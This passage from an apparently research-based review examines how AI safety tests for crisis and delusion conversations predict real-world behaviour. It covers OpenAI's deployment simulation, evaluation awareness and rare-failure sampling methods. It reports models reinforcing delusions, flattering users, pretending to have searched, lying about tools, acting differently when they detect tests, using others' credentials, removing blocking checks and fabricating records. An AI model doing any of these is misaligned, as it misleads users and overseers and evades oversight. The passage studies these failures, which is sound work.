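Every difference between the groups was significant, but no difference within a group was. Nicholls and colleagues used a sample size of only 12, the number of messages that every model received at every length. This was the right choice for testing whether the result would hold for other messages from Lee. It can't show whether the result would hold for a different person with a different delusion, because Lee is the only case in the study.

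Conversation history pushed models' risk scores in opposite directions. With no history, GPT-4o had a risk score of 0.77 and GPT-5.2 Instant had one of 0.33. After 50 turns the scores were 1.50 and 0.04, so the gap more than tripled. A single-message test would have identified the safer model but badly underestimated how much safer it was. DistressBench can't settle whether this happens more widely. Models scored lower on its longer conversations (68.5% against 74.2%), but those conversations may simply be harder, and nearly all of them have just three user messages, fixed in advance.

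*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a later study of 15 models over 30 simulated days, criticises this one for covering only five models and for using a script that adapted to the chatbot's replies. The criticism about the number of models is fair. The adaptive script matters less, because the researcher improvised only while creating the transcript, and all five models then received the same text.

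A more serious problem is that none of the five models wrote the chatbot's side of the transcript. GPT-5.2 or Claude might have challenged Lee long before turn 116, in which case their own users would seldom reach that point. The study measures how a model recovers from a bad start, as does Anthropic's test that continues old conversations from the middle.

### OpenAI's clinician comparisons

Human experts graded the replies in OpenAI's comparison, which is a real advantage, but the company published little about the design:

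| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies from GPT-4o to the new GPT-5 | *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 507 |

The three values of *n* add up to 1,814, and OpenAI says clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies, so *n* probably counts replies rather than conversations. The replies could come from far fewer conversations.

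OpenAI gives neither the failure rates nor any confidence intervals. The 39% fall could be from 50% to 30.5%, or from 20% to 12.2%. If half of the 677 replies came from each model and all were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from about 26% to 50% in the first case and from 13% to 57% in the second. In both cases, the new model was probably better on these conversations, but the difference between 39% and 52% would not be statistically significant, so the figures are poor evidence that the update helped more with self-harm than with psychosis.

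OpenAI's later figures are not comparable with these. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", again without giving a test size or interval. This figure measures a rise in good replies, while the clinicians measured a fall in bad ones. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 60% to 90%, which would reduce bad replies by 75%, or from 20% to 30%, which would reduce them by only 12.5%.

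### Apps and developer interfaces

Most evaluators send their prompts through an application programming interface (API), which developers use to build a model into their own software. Most of the public uses an app, where the company may add standing instructions, filters and banners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Transluce found that, apart from the crisis-resource banners, models were not generally safer in the apps.

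This is somewhat surprising, because the instructions in Anthropic's app sharply cut Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate on harmful requests. An app's effect evidently varies from slice to slice, so evaluators have to measure it for each one. Transluce could access older models such as GPT-4o only through the API, so its comparison between old and new models may not reflect what users of the old apps experienced.

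Banners complicate any test that looks for a hotline in the reply itself. In the sample of 200 DistressBench conversations, 41.5% of the final replies named no crisis line or emergency service. In an app with a banner, the banner could have supplied one, but not the safety step specific to the user's situation that some of the checklists asked for.

Filters can have the opposite effect. Through the API service that Scale AI used, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user grew increasingly agitated and 0.8% in those about suicidal thoughts or plans. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter was Anthropic's or the API service's, and they note that users of the consumer app may never encounter it.

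The empty replies reversed a comparison between two versions. With those replies included, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and Fable 5 scored 69.4%. On the 668 conversations that both models answered, Fable 5.1 scored 72.6% and Fable 5 scored 74.9%, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. The second comparison is more useful for judging which model writes better replies, but the first is more relevant to a company choosing a model for its own crisis service through the same API, because an empty reply is a bad reply.

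### Whether the tests agree on the order of models

Most pairs of these tests have too few models in common to check whether they rank models in the same order. DistressBench and Lee's study share none. OpenAI's comparison and Lee's study share only GPT-4o, and comparing rankings requires at least two shared models.

The test results do broadly agree that GPT-4o is less safe than its successors. OpenAI's clinicians preferred the updated GPT-5, and Nicholls and colleagues found GPT-5.2 Instant much safer. Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for a group of older models that included GPT-4o. Because the three tests differed in design, users and graders, their agreement is better evidence than any one of them provides.

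The studies also partly agree on how developers' models rank. In *DelusionEval*, Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions 12.3% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.1% and Grok 4.20 62.3%. Nicholls and colleagues found the same order in earlier versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, although they could not separate Gemini from Grok. Newer models are not always safer, however, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions 61.9% of the time and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 47.7%.

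Model rankings can change with the behaviour tested, and a model family that does well with suicidal users can do badly with deluded ones. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the company Mpathic tested six models on 300 role-played conversations about suicide designed by 50 clinicians. According to a press release carried by the American broadcaster WBOC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies, and no model led on everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also among the top performers. Yet Transluce names Gemini 2.5 among the older models that reinforced delusions or mania most often.

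Transluce's evaluation and DistressBench seem to give conflicting results for Chinese models. The technology site Digital Trends reported that these models did worse overall in Transluce's evaluation and rarely directed users to human support. In DistressBench, Kimi K2P6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 75.2%, significantly more than any Claude or Gemini model. DeepSeek's two models scored about 69%, about the same as several of Google's.

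These results may be compatible, since the two tests may have used different versions of these models, and delusions are central to Transluce's evaluation but a small part of DistressBench. Reply length could also matter, because longer replies tend to meet more checklist items. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, the leading model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, fell from first place to seventh. They think this adjustment goes too far, because naming a crisis line or making a safety plan takes words. Changing the graders had much less effect. A panel with three different language models gave lower scores but almost the same ranking (rank correlation 0.996).

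Evaluators can check this disagreement because Transluce has released its transcripts and grading results. They would have to match the exact model versions in the two tests and compare one behaviour at a time, such as how often each model directs a user to human help. Comparing overall impressions would mostly show that the tests measure different things.

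## Whether slice scores predict behaviour after release

When two tests disagree, their scores alone can't show which is closer to real use. Researchers have to turn the scores into forecasts and compare them with the replies users get after release. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for a series of GPT-5 models, in the most direct test so far. They compared forecasts from hard sets with forecasts from *deployment simulation*, which replays past real conversations with a new model.

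### How deployment simulation works

Suppose a developer is about to replace model Y with model X. The method has five steps:

1. The evaluators draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Model X writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
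4. A grader with fixed instructions marks the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader marks a sample of X's real replies, and the evaluators compare the result with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from unsafe help with self-harm to lying about tools. They forecast the rate of each as a share of all replies, not of the replies in one slice. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, for example, the grader flagged 3.7 in every 100,000 replies for self-harm. An evaluator who wants the failure rate for people in crisis still has to measure separately how common conversations with them are.

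The sample also excludes Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who write about suicide may use Temporary Chats or opt out of data use more often than others, though that is a guess. Because X writes only one reply per conversation, the simulation can miss failures that build up over several of X's own replies, though in early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

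### Predicting the direction of a change

The hard sets in the comparison are OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI reports scores on them in its system cards. They cover nine of the 20 categories. For each one, Williams and colleagues checked whether the hard-set failure rate moved in the same direction as the real rate from one model to the next. Three model changes (GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.1 to 5.2, and 5.2 to 5.4) and nine categories give 27 cases:

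| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Hard set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

OpenAI's headline figures, 92% for simulation and 54% for the hard sets, rest on 13 cases. Only four of these come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcome. Three of the hard sets' six misses concern extremism. Every model had a 0% failure rate on the extremism set, so the set predicted neither an increase nor a decrease and was counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten cases and the hard sets in seven.

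The evidence that simulation predicts better than the hard set is weak. Simulation was right and the hard set wrong in five of the 13 cases, and the reverse never happened, which gives *p* = 0.06 in an exact McNemar test. Excluding extremism leaves only two such cases, and *p* rises to 0.5. Both tests assume that the cases are independent, but a model that is more permissive in general will fail more often in several categories at once.

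The extremism misses do matter in practice, though. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies, while the rate on the hard set stayed at zero. A set that no model fails can't show a change like this, even if it has many prompts.

### Predicting the rate itself

A failure rate on a hard set is not a forecast for real traffic, so Williams and colleagues had to convert it. For each category they fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales,

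log(real rate) = α × log(hard-set failure rate) + β,

to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then entered GPT-5.4's hard-set result and read off a forecast. Each line has two unknowns and only three points, so the data offer almost no check on the fit.

For hateful content, the three earlier models failed 11.7%, 15.9% and 2.1% of the hard set, and their real rates were 11.4, 38.0 and 17.8 per 100,000. The model with the lowest failure rate on the hard set did not have the lowest real rate. The slope α is about 0.16, so halving the hard-set failure rate would lower the forecast by only about 10%. GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of the hard set, which gave a forecast of 18.6 per 100,000. Simulation had forecast 25.1, and the real rate was 39.0.

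The conversion also fails when a model passes every prompt, because zero has no logarithm. The researchers therefore estimated the failure rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1) for *K* failures in *N* prompts. This counts a result with no failures as half a failure, so the forecast then depends on the size of the set. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard set for non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud. The forecast from that set was 0.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 11.4. With that category's slope of about 0.8, passing every prompt in a set ten times as large would have lowered the forecast to about 0.1.

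Simulation gave a better GPT-5.4 forecast than the hard sets in six of the nine categories, with *p* = 0.047 for the average score. Nearly all of its advantage came from non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism. The hard sets did better on harassment, violence and self-harm.

That *p*-value is one of three that Williams and colleagues report. The forecasts that OpenAI registered on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, gave *p* = 0.13. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which gave *p* = 0.006. They then found a mistake in the hard-set forecasts, and correcting it raised *p* to 0.047. They say that this last result should not count as confirmation. It is suggestive evidence from nine categories and one release.

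### Against the assumption that nothing changes

A much cheaper forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Simulation did better than this in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). The study therefore found no overall gain over assuming no change. Some of the forecasts, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | No-change forecast | Simulation forecast | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
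|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Simulation detected a threefold rise in lying about tools before release. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the simulation's forecast, whereas a forecast of no change was off by a factor of about three.

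The last three rows cover the crisis conversations, and simulation did worse than the no-change forecast in all of them. For emotional reliance, simulation forecast a rate below the old model's, but the real rate more than doubled. The self-harm result is weaker evidence because the two forecasts were nearly equal and the real rate is uncertain. If the sample held about 700,000 replies, the real rate of 3.7 per 100,000 comes from about 26 replies, and its 95% interval is 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. The no-change forecast is just inside that interval and the simulation forecast is just above it.

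The average score is also a poor guide to rare failures. For a forecast *p* and a real rate *r*, it is the average over categories of

−[ *r* log *p* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*) ],

with lower values better. An error on a common behaviour therefore counts far more than an equally large relative error on a rare one. The difference between the two forecasts for fabricated facts weighs about 700 times as much as the difference for self-harm. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured simulation. Neither the 0.66 nor the 0.047 can settle how well the method works on the rarest categories.

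Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in only 3 of the other 9. But the no-change forecast is certain to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the first group, and a developer has to decide how far to trust a forecast of change before release, when nobody knows which categories will be in that group.

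Two other summary figures are less impressive than they sound. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Any reasonable forecast will correlate well when some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

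### Where the forecasts go wrong

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Since the model and the conversations are the same, any gap between those replies and the real ones must come from the simulation. This gap explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the simulation's software and the live product's. They have since changed the simulation's software, which should improve the forecasts, but the new forecasts still have to be compared with a real release.

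In the typical category, the rate in real traffic also varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes that OpenAI made to the product in the meantime may have caused some of that variation. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, which they did not do in this study.

The grader is a harder problem because both the forecast and the rate measured after release depend on it. If it wrongly flags 5 in every 100,000 acceptable replies, those flags raise both numbers and make the forecast look more accurate than it is. That error rate corresponds to a specificity of 99.995%, far better than most graders achieve, yet it would still exceed the whole measured rate for self-harm. Agreement between the two numbers is therefore evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the grader is right. For several kinds of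 deception, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may be harder to read in future models.

All this evidence comes from OpenAI, which developed the method, chose the categories and ran the graders. It also holds the conversations, so nobody else can repeat the study on the same data. The team registered its forecasts and published the results that went against it, including corrections that weakened its case. Still, an independent test on another developer's traffic would be stronger evidence than another test by OpenAI.

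### Why a precise score can fail to predict

On OpenAI's hard set for self-harm, the failure rate fell by 72%, from 4.7% with GPT-5.2 to 1.3% with GPT-5.4. In real traffic, the measured rate fell by about a quarter. Testing more prompts would have made the 1.3% figure more precise but no closer to what happened in use.

One reason is that the prompts in a hard set are not a fair sample. Suppose that 2% of the real messages in a slice resemble the hard set and the other 98% are ordinary. The old model fails 50% of the hard messages and 1% of the ordinary ones, for a total of

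0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.98%.

The new model fails 25% of the hard messages and 2% of the ordinary ones, for an overall failure rate of 2.46%. Failures on the hard set fall by half, but users get about a quarter more bad replies. The reverse happened with violent wrongdoing from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, where failures on the hard set rose from 1.8% to 4.1% while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Choosing prompts because earlier models failed on them also distorts the comparison when it includes one of those models.

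The software around a model, called a scaffold, can also affect its scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran safety benchmarks through several scaffolds. One that splits a task into parts and combines the results caused about one extra failure in every 14 cases. Across the whole study, however, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. A developer should test a model in the scaffold it plans to release, but this won't make up for a poor choice of prompts.

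A test also can't measure a kind of failure it doesn't cover. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Before release, OpenAI checked the update with expert trials and test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality, but did not catch the problem. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model for long-running tasks internally saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests did not cover, and that the company paused access.

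Replaying real conversations can help here because nobody has to think of the failure first. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later detected it when they ran their audit on simulated conversations for that model. This is one success, on a fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about. Old conversations may also miss problems that depend on a new product feature.

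The gap also appears outside OpenAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. It cites a medical study in which models that scored well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous replies in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can detect that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts as real use or tests. It classified as tests 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of traditional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated conversations. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

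These results don't explain why the hard sets predicted real use less well than simulation did. The traditional tests in this experiment covered coding, maths, scheming and cheating on tasks, not crisis conversations or refusals. OpenAI's hard sets consist of real users' prompts, and OpenAI says its tests drawn from real traffic do not have this problem. Invented crisis prompts might have it, but the evidence that models can recognise tests is weaker for ordinary chat than for AI agents. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 at telling chat tests from real chats, where 0.5 is guessing. With AI agents, the best score was 0.95.

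A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while answering. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of test runs, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. It may sometimes notice a test without writing that it has. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

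The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite when it compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

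The purpose a model attributes to the test may explain the difference. The models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that this was an evaluation, the success rate did not change significantly. Naming the right purpose raised it substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in the open model Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of following instructions than when it treated them as a test of its limits.

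Test recognition can therefore make a measured failure rate too low or too high. None of these studies used crisis conversations, so the direction of the error there is unknown. Rankings may be less affected. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that models with better scores on the warnings test still tended to do better in real use. That finding is based on six models and a rough match between test cases and real ones.

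An AI agent can also recognise a deployment simulation. When the agent uses tools, another model has to invent the tools' responses, and an inconsistent response can reveal the simulation. Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a real and a simulated one chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

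### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators have no access to private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older ChatGPT models and people who got free access and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations to forecast how often each model would misbehave after release. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right in 50%.

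This is better than one might expect from data two to three years old, but some of the errors behind the average are large. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were much larger for behaviours that depend on tools and long tasks, which WildChat hardly contains. About two thirds of its conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting.

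WildChat is less useful for crisis slices. If suicidal signs were as common in it as in ChatGPT's traffic in 2025, 100,000 conversations would contain about 50 relevant messages. People who know their chats will be published probably write about suicide less often. At GPT-5.4's real rate, the grader would flag about four replies for self-harm, and chance alone could make the count one or eight.

The public data are more useful for comparing companies, because every model can answer the same ordinary messages. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulated stress tests, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.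 A second judge, o3, gave nearly the same order, but it is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias. They had no real failure rates for the other developers' models. Both methods may also mostly reflect general quality rather than rare, serious failures.

Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. Missing reasoning seems to be a smaller obstacle than missing conversations.

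### Failures too rare to replay

Deployment simulation finds a failure only if the sample contains a conversation that triggers it. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations. Yet a service with a billion conversations a month would still produce about 100 such failures. The grader would also have to pick out the few real failures in the sample. With a specificity of 99.99%, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of the 30 million replies.

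OpenAI says its experiments are limited to behaviours that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages. The limit is higher for new kinds of misbehaviour. With 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, the researchers could rule out only new kinds that would occur in at least 0.003% of replies, or about 20 times in the sample. This assumes that the audit notices every behaviour with ten or more examples.

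Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Stress tests instead create the dangerous situation on purpose. OpenAI now uses AI agents that keep changing a task until a model misbehaves. According to OpenAI, these agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records to replace lost ones. Such a search can show that a failure is possible and whether the safeguards catch it, but not how often users will encounter it.

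OpenAI used both approaches for its later model GPT-6 Astra. It replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. It also reported results on difficult requests from real users and from people hired to attack the model.

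## Estimating failures too rare to see in testing

If a failure has a probability of one in a million per reply, a service that sends a million replies a day can expect one a day. A test of 10,000 replies would miss it 99% of the time. By the rule of three, finding no failures in that test puts the failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 300 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million replies without a failure. Estimating the rate itself with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 100 million replies.

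Newer statistical methods try to estimate the failure rate from thousands of replies instead of millions. Most test a less safe variant of the model, in which the failure is common, and use the results to estimate the original model's rate.

Wu and Hilton (2024) first posed the problem in this form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied small models that always choose the most likely next token, and estimated how often a random input would make the model choose a particular rare token. Searching for inputs that produce the token worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both worked better than plain sampling. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), covers probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Later work mostly keeps the prompt fixed and estimates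 how often the model's random choices of tokens lead to a bad reply.

### Importance sampling

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the original model writes reply *x* to a given prompt, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the less safe variant writes it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The original model's failure probability is the sum of *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*) over all possible replies. Multiplying and dividing by *Q*(*x*) doesn't change the sum:

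Σ *P*(*x*) *h*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [ *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) ] × *h*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over the variant's replies. The evaluator can therefore draw *k* replies from the variant and compute

estimate = (1/*k*) Σ [ *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*) ] × *h*(*xᵢ*).

The ratio *P*/*Q* is the reply's weight. The evaluator can calculate it exactly because each model assigns a probability to every token of a reply. Over many repetitions, the estimate averages out to the true failure probability, as long as the variant can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

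Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful reply with a probability of 0.0001, and the variant gives it 20% of the time. The weight of that reply is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. If the evaluator draws 100 replies from the variant and 20 are harmful, the estimate is

20 × 0.0005 / 100 = 0.0001.

The number of harmful replies will vary by about 4 in either direction, so the relative standard error is 20%. Plain sampling would need 250,000 replies to match that precision.

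### How a few huge weights can ruin the estimate

Now suppose the original model can also give a second harmful reply with probability 0.0003, and the variant gives that reply with probability 0.001. The true failure probability is then 0.0004, and the second reply has a weight of 0.0003/0.001 = 0.3. In 90% of samples of 100, the second reply never appears, and the estimate is about 0.0001, a quarter of the true value. When it appears once, it adds 0.3/100 = 0.003, and the estimate is nearly eight times too high. The average estimate over many samples of 100 is still correct, but the estimate from almost any one of them is badly wrong.

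Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If the variant fails at rate *r*, then

(relative standard error)² = [ (1 − *r*) + *D* ] / (*rk*).

*D* measures how unevenly the variant raises the probabilities of the different harmful replies. It is zero if the variant makes all of them more likely by the same factor. In the example, the second reply raises *D* from 0 to 112 and the relative standard error from 20% to 237%. Plain sampling would now need only about 450 replies to match the precision of 100 from the variant.

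Nine samples out of ten show no sign of the problem, because every harmful reply in them has the same small weight, just as it would if the second reply didn't exist. Yang and colleagues warn that checking the spread of the observed weights can't reveal failures that the sample has missed.

Long replies make the problem worse because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If the variant gives each token of a harmful reply a probability 5% lower than the original does, the weight after 200 tokens is (1/0.95)²⁰⁰, or about 28,500. A variant that fails often can therefore be a worse choice than one that fails less often but stays closer to the original model.

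### How well importance sampling works

Angell and colleagues collected 10,000 answers per request to check an importance-sampling method, and used them to find how many "safe" requests eventually get a harmful reply. For each of their five open models, they chose one less safe variant, using a tenth of the 313 requests to find a setting that kept the error low. They then drew 1,000 replies per request from the variant. Most of the estimates agreed with those from the 10,000 answers drawn directly from the original models. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

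They also tested two failures that ordinary questions can trigger: sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and hallucination, or making up facts. They used 20 questions for each. On both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer failure.

These tests don't cover the one-in-a-million failures that motivate the method. With 10,000 direct answers, the smallest observable rate above zero is one in 10,000, and a single harmful answer is compatible with a true rate from 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues compared only requests with at least one harmful direct answer. For one request, their method estimated Phi-4's failure probability at five in a trillion, which is too low to check by sampling.

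Yang and colleagues checked much rarer events by choosing ones whose probability they could work out another way. In most of their tests, the event is a particular token appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. They got a precise reference value by adding up the model's own probability for that token at each step of ordinary texts, which works even if the token never appears. They tested 319 events on two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

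For events on the smaller model with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of estimates based on 128 texts from a specially trained variant typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method used on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling, even including the computing used to train the variant. For one event with a probability of about one in 390, it used about 60 times more, because training the variant took far more computing than it saved on sampling. The results show that importance sampling can work for events as rare as one in a billion, but not that it works for harmful replies from a large model, for which there is no such shortcut to a reference value.

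Importance sampling doesn't reduce grader error either, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's replies. A single false flag can also greatly inflate an estimate. In the first example, acceptable replies have an average weight of about 1.25, compared with 0.0005 for the harmful one. One false flag among 100 replies would raise the estimate from 0.0001 to more than 0.012. People should therefore check any flagged reply with a large weight.

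The method needs token probabilities from both models, and in practice access to the original model's weights, which outside evaluators don't have for most leading systems. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single messages and on models that don't reason before answering. In a longer conversation, the evaluator would also have to simulate the user's response to each reply, and the importance weights would multiply over several turns. In a crisis slice, if the model's rare failure is to overlook a hint of suicidal intent, the variant has to overlook the same hints. A variant that is only more willing to help with harmful requests may not do that.

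### Sampling without a variant

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model instead of a variant. The model writes many replies in parallel, and the method pauses them at regular points. At each pause, it copies the partial replies that look likely to turn harmful and drops some of the others.

For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 partial replies look likely to turn harmful. The method might continue 50 copies of each of those 10, with each copy counting as 1/50 of a reply, and 500 of the other 990, with each counting as about two. Poor guesses about which replies are risky make the final estimate noisier but don't bias it, because the total weight of each group stays the same.

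Liu, Didier and colleagues compared this method with Angell and colleagues' on Llama-3.1-8B. Each method had 1,024 samples per run, and the errors below are for the average of five runs:

| Type of request | Rate in 10,000 direct answers | Harmful share of importance-sampling replies | Error of importance sampling | Error of weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 31% | 14% |
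| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 129% | 26% |

The third column suggests why importance sampling did badly. The variant failed barely more often than the original model on illegal goods and less often on the other two, so sampling from it had no advantage. The comparison shows that importance sampling can do badly with a poor variant, but it is weak evidence against using a well-chosen one. These failures also aren't rare. By the binomial formula, the average of five plain samples of the same size would have standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so neither method clearly beat plain sampling.

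The best version of the weighted ensemble was about twice as efficient as plain sampling in a test with a tiny story-writing model and a toxic outcome that occurs about once in 80,000 stories. Estimates from individual runs still varied by more than the rate itself.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage over importance sampling when the definition of failure changes. In another story test, Liu, Didier and colleagues widened the definition of "toxic" to cover 6.6 times as many stories and reused the samples they already had. The error of importance sampling rose from 3% to 58%, because its variant of the model had learned to produce only the original kind of failure. The versions of the weighted ensemble that used the model's internal activity had errors of no more than about 2%. A simpler version doesn't need access to the model's internals because it scores partial replies with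 the grader, but the evaluator must still be able to pause and copy replies. This version works poorly when the early part of a reply gives no sign of what is coming.

### Logit path extrapolation

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe variant, but they don't reweight its replies. They measure how often models in between the variant and the original fail, and extend the trend. At each token, both models compute logits, the scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities. The method blends them:

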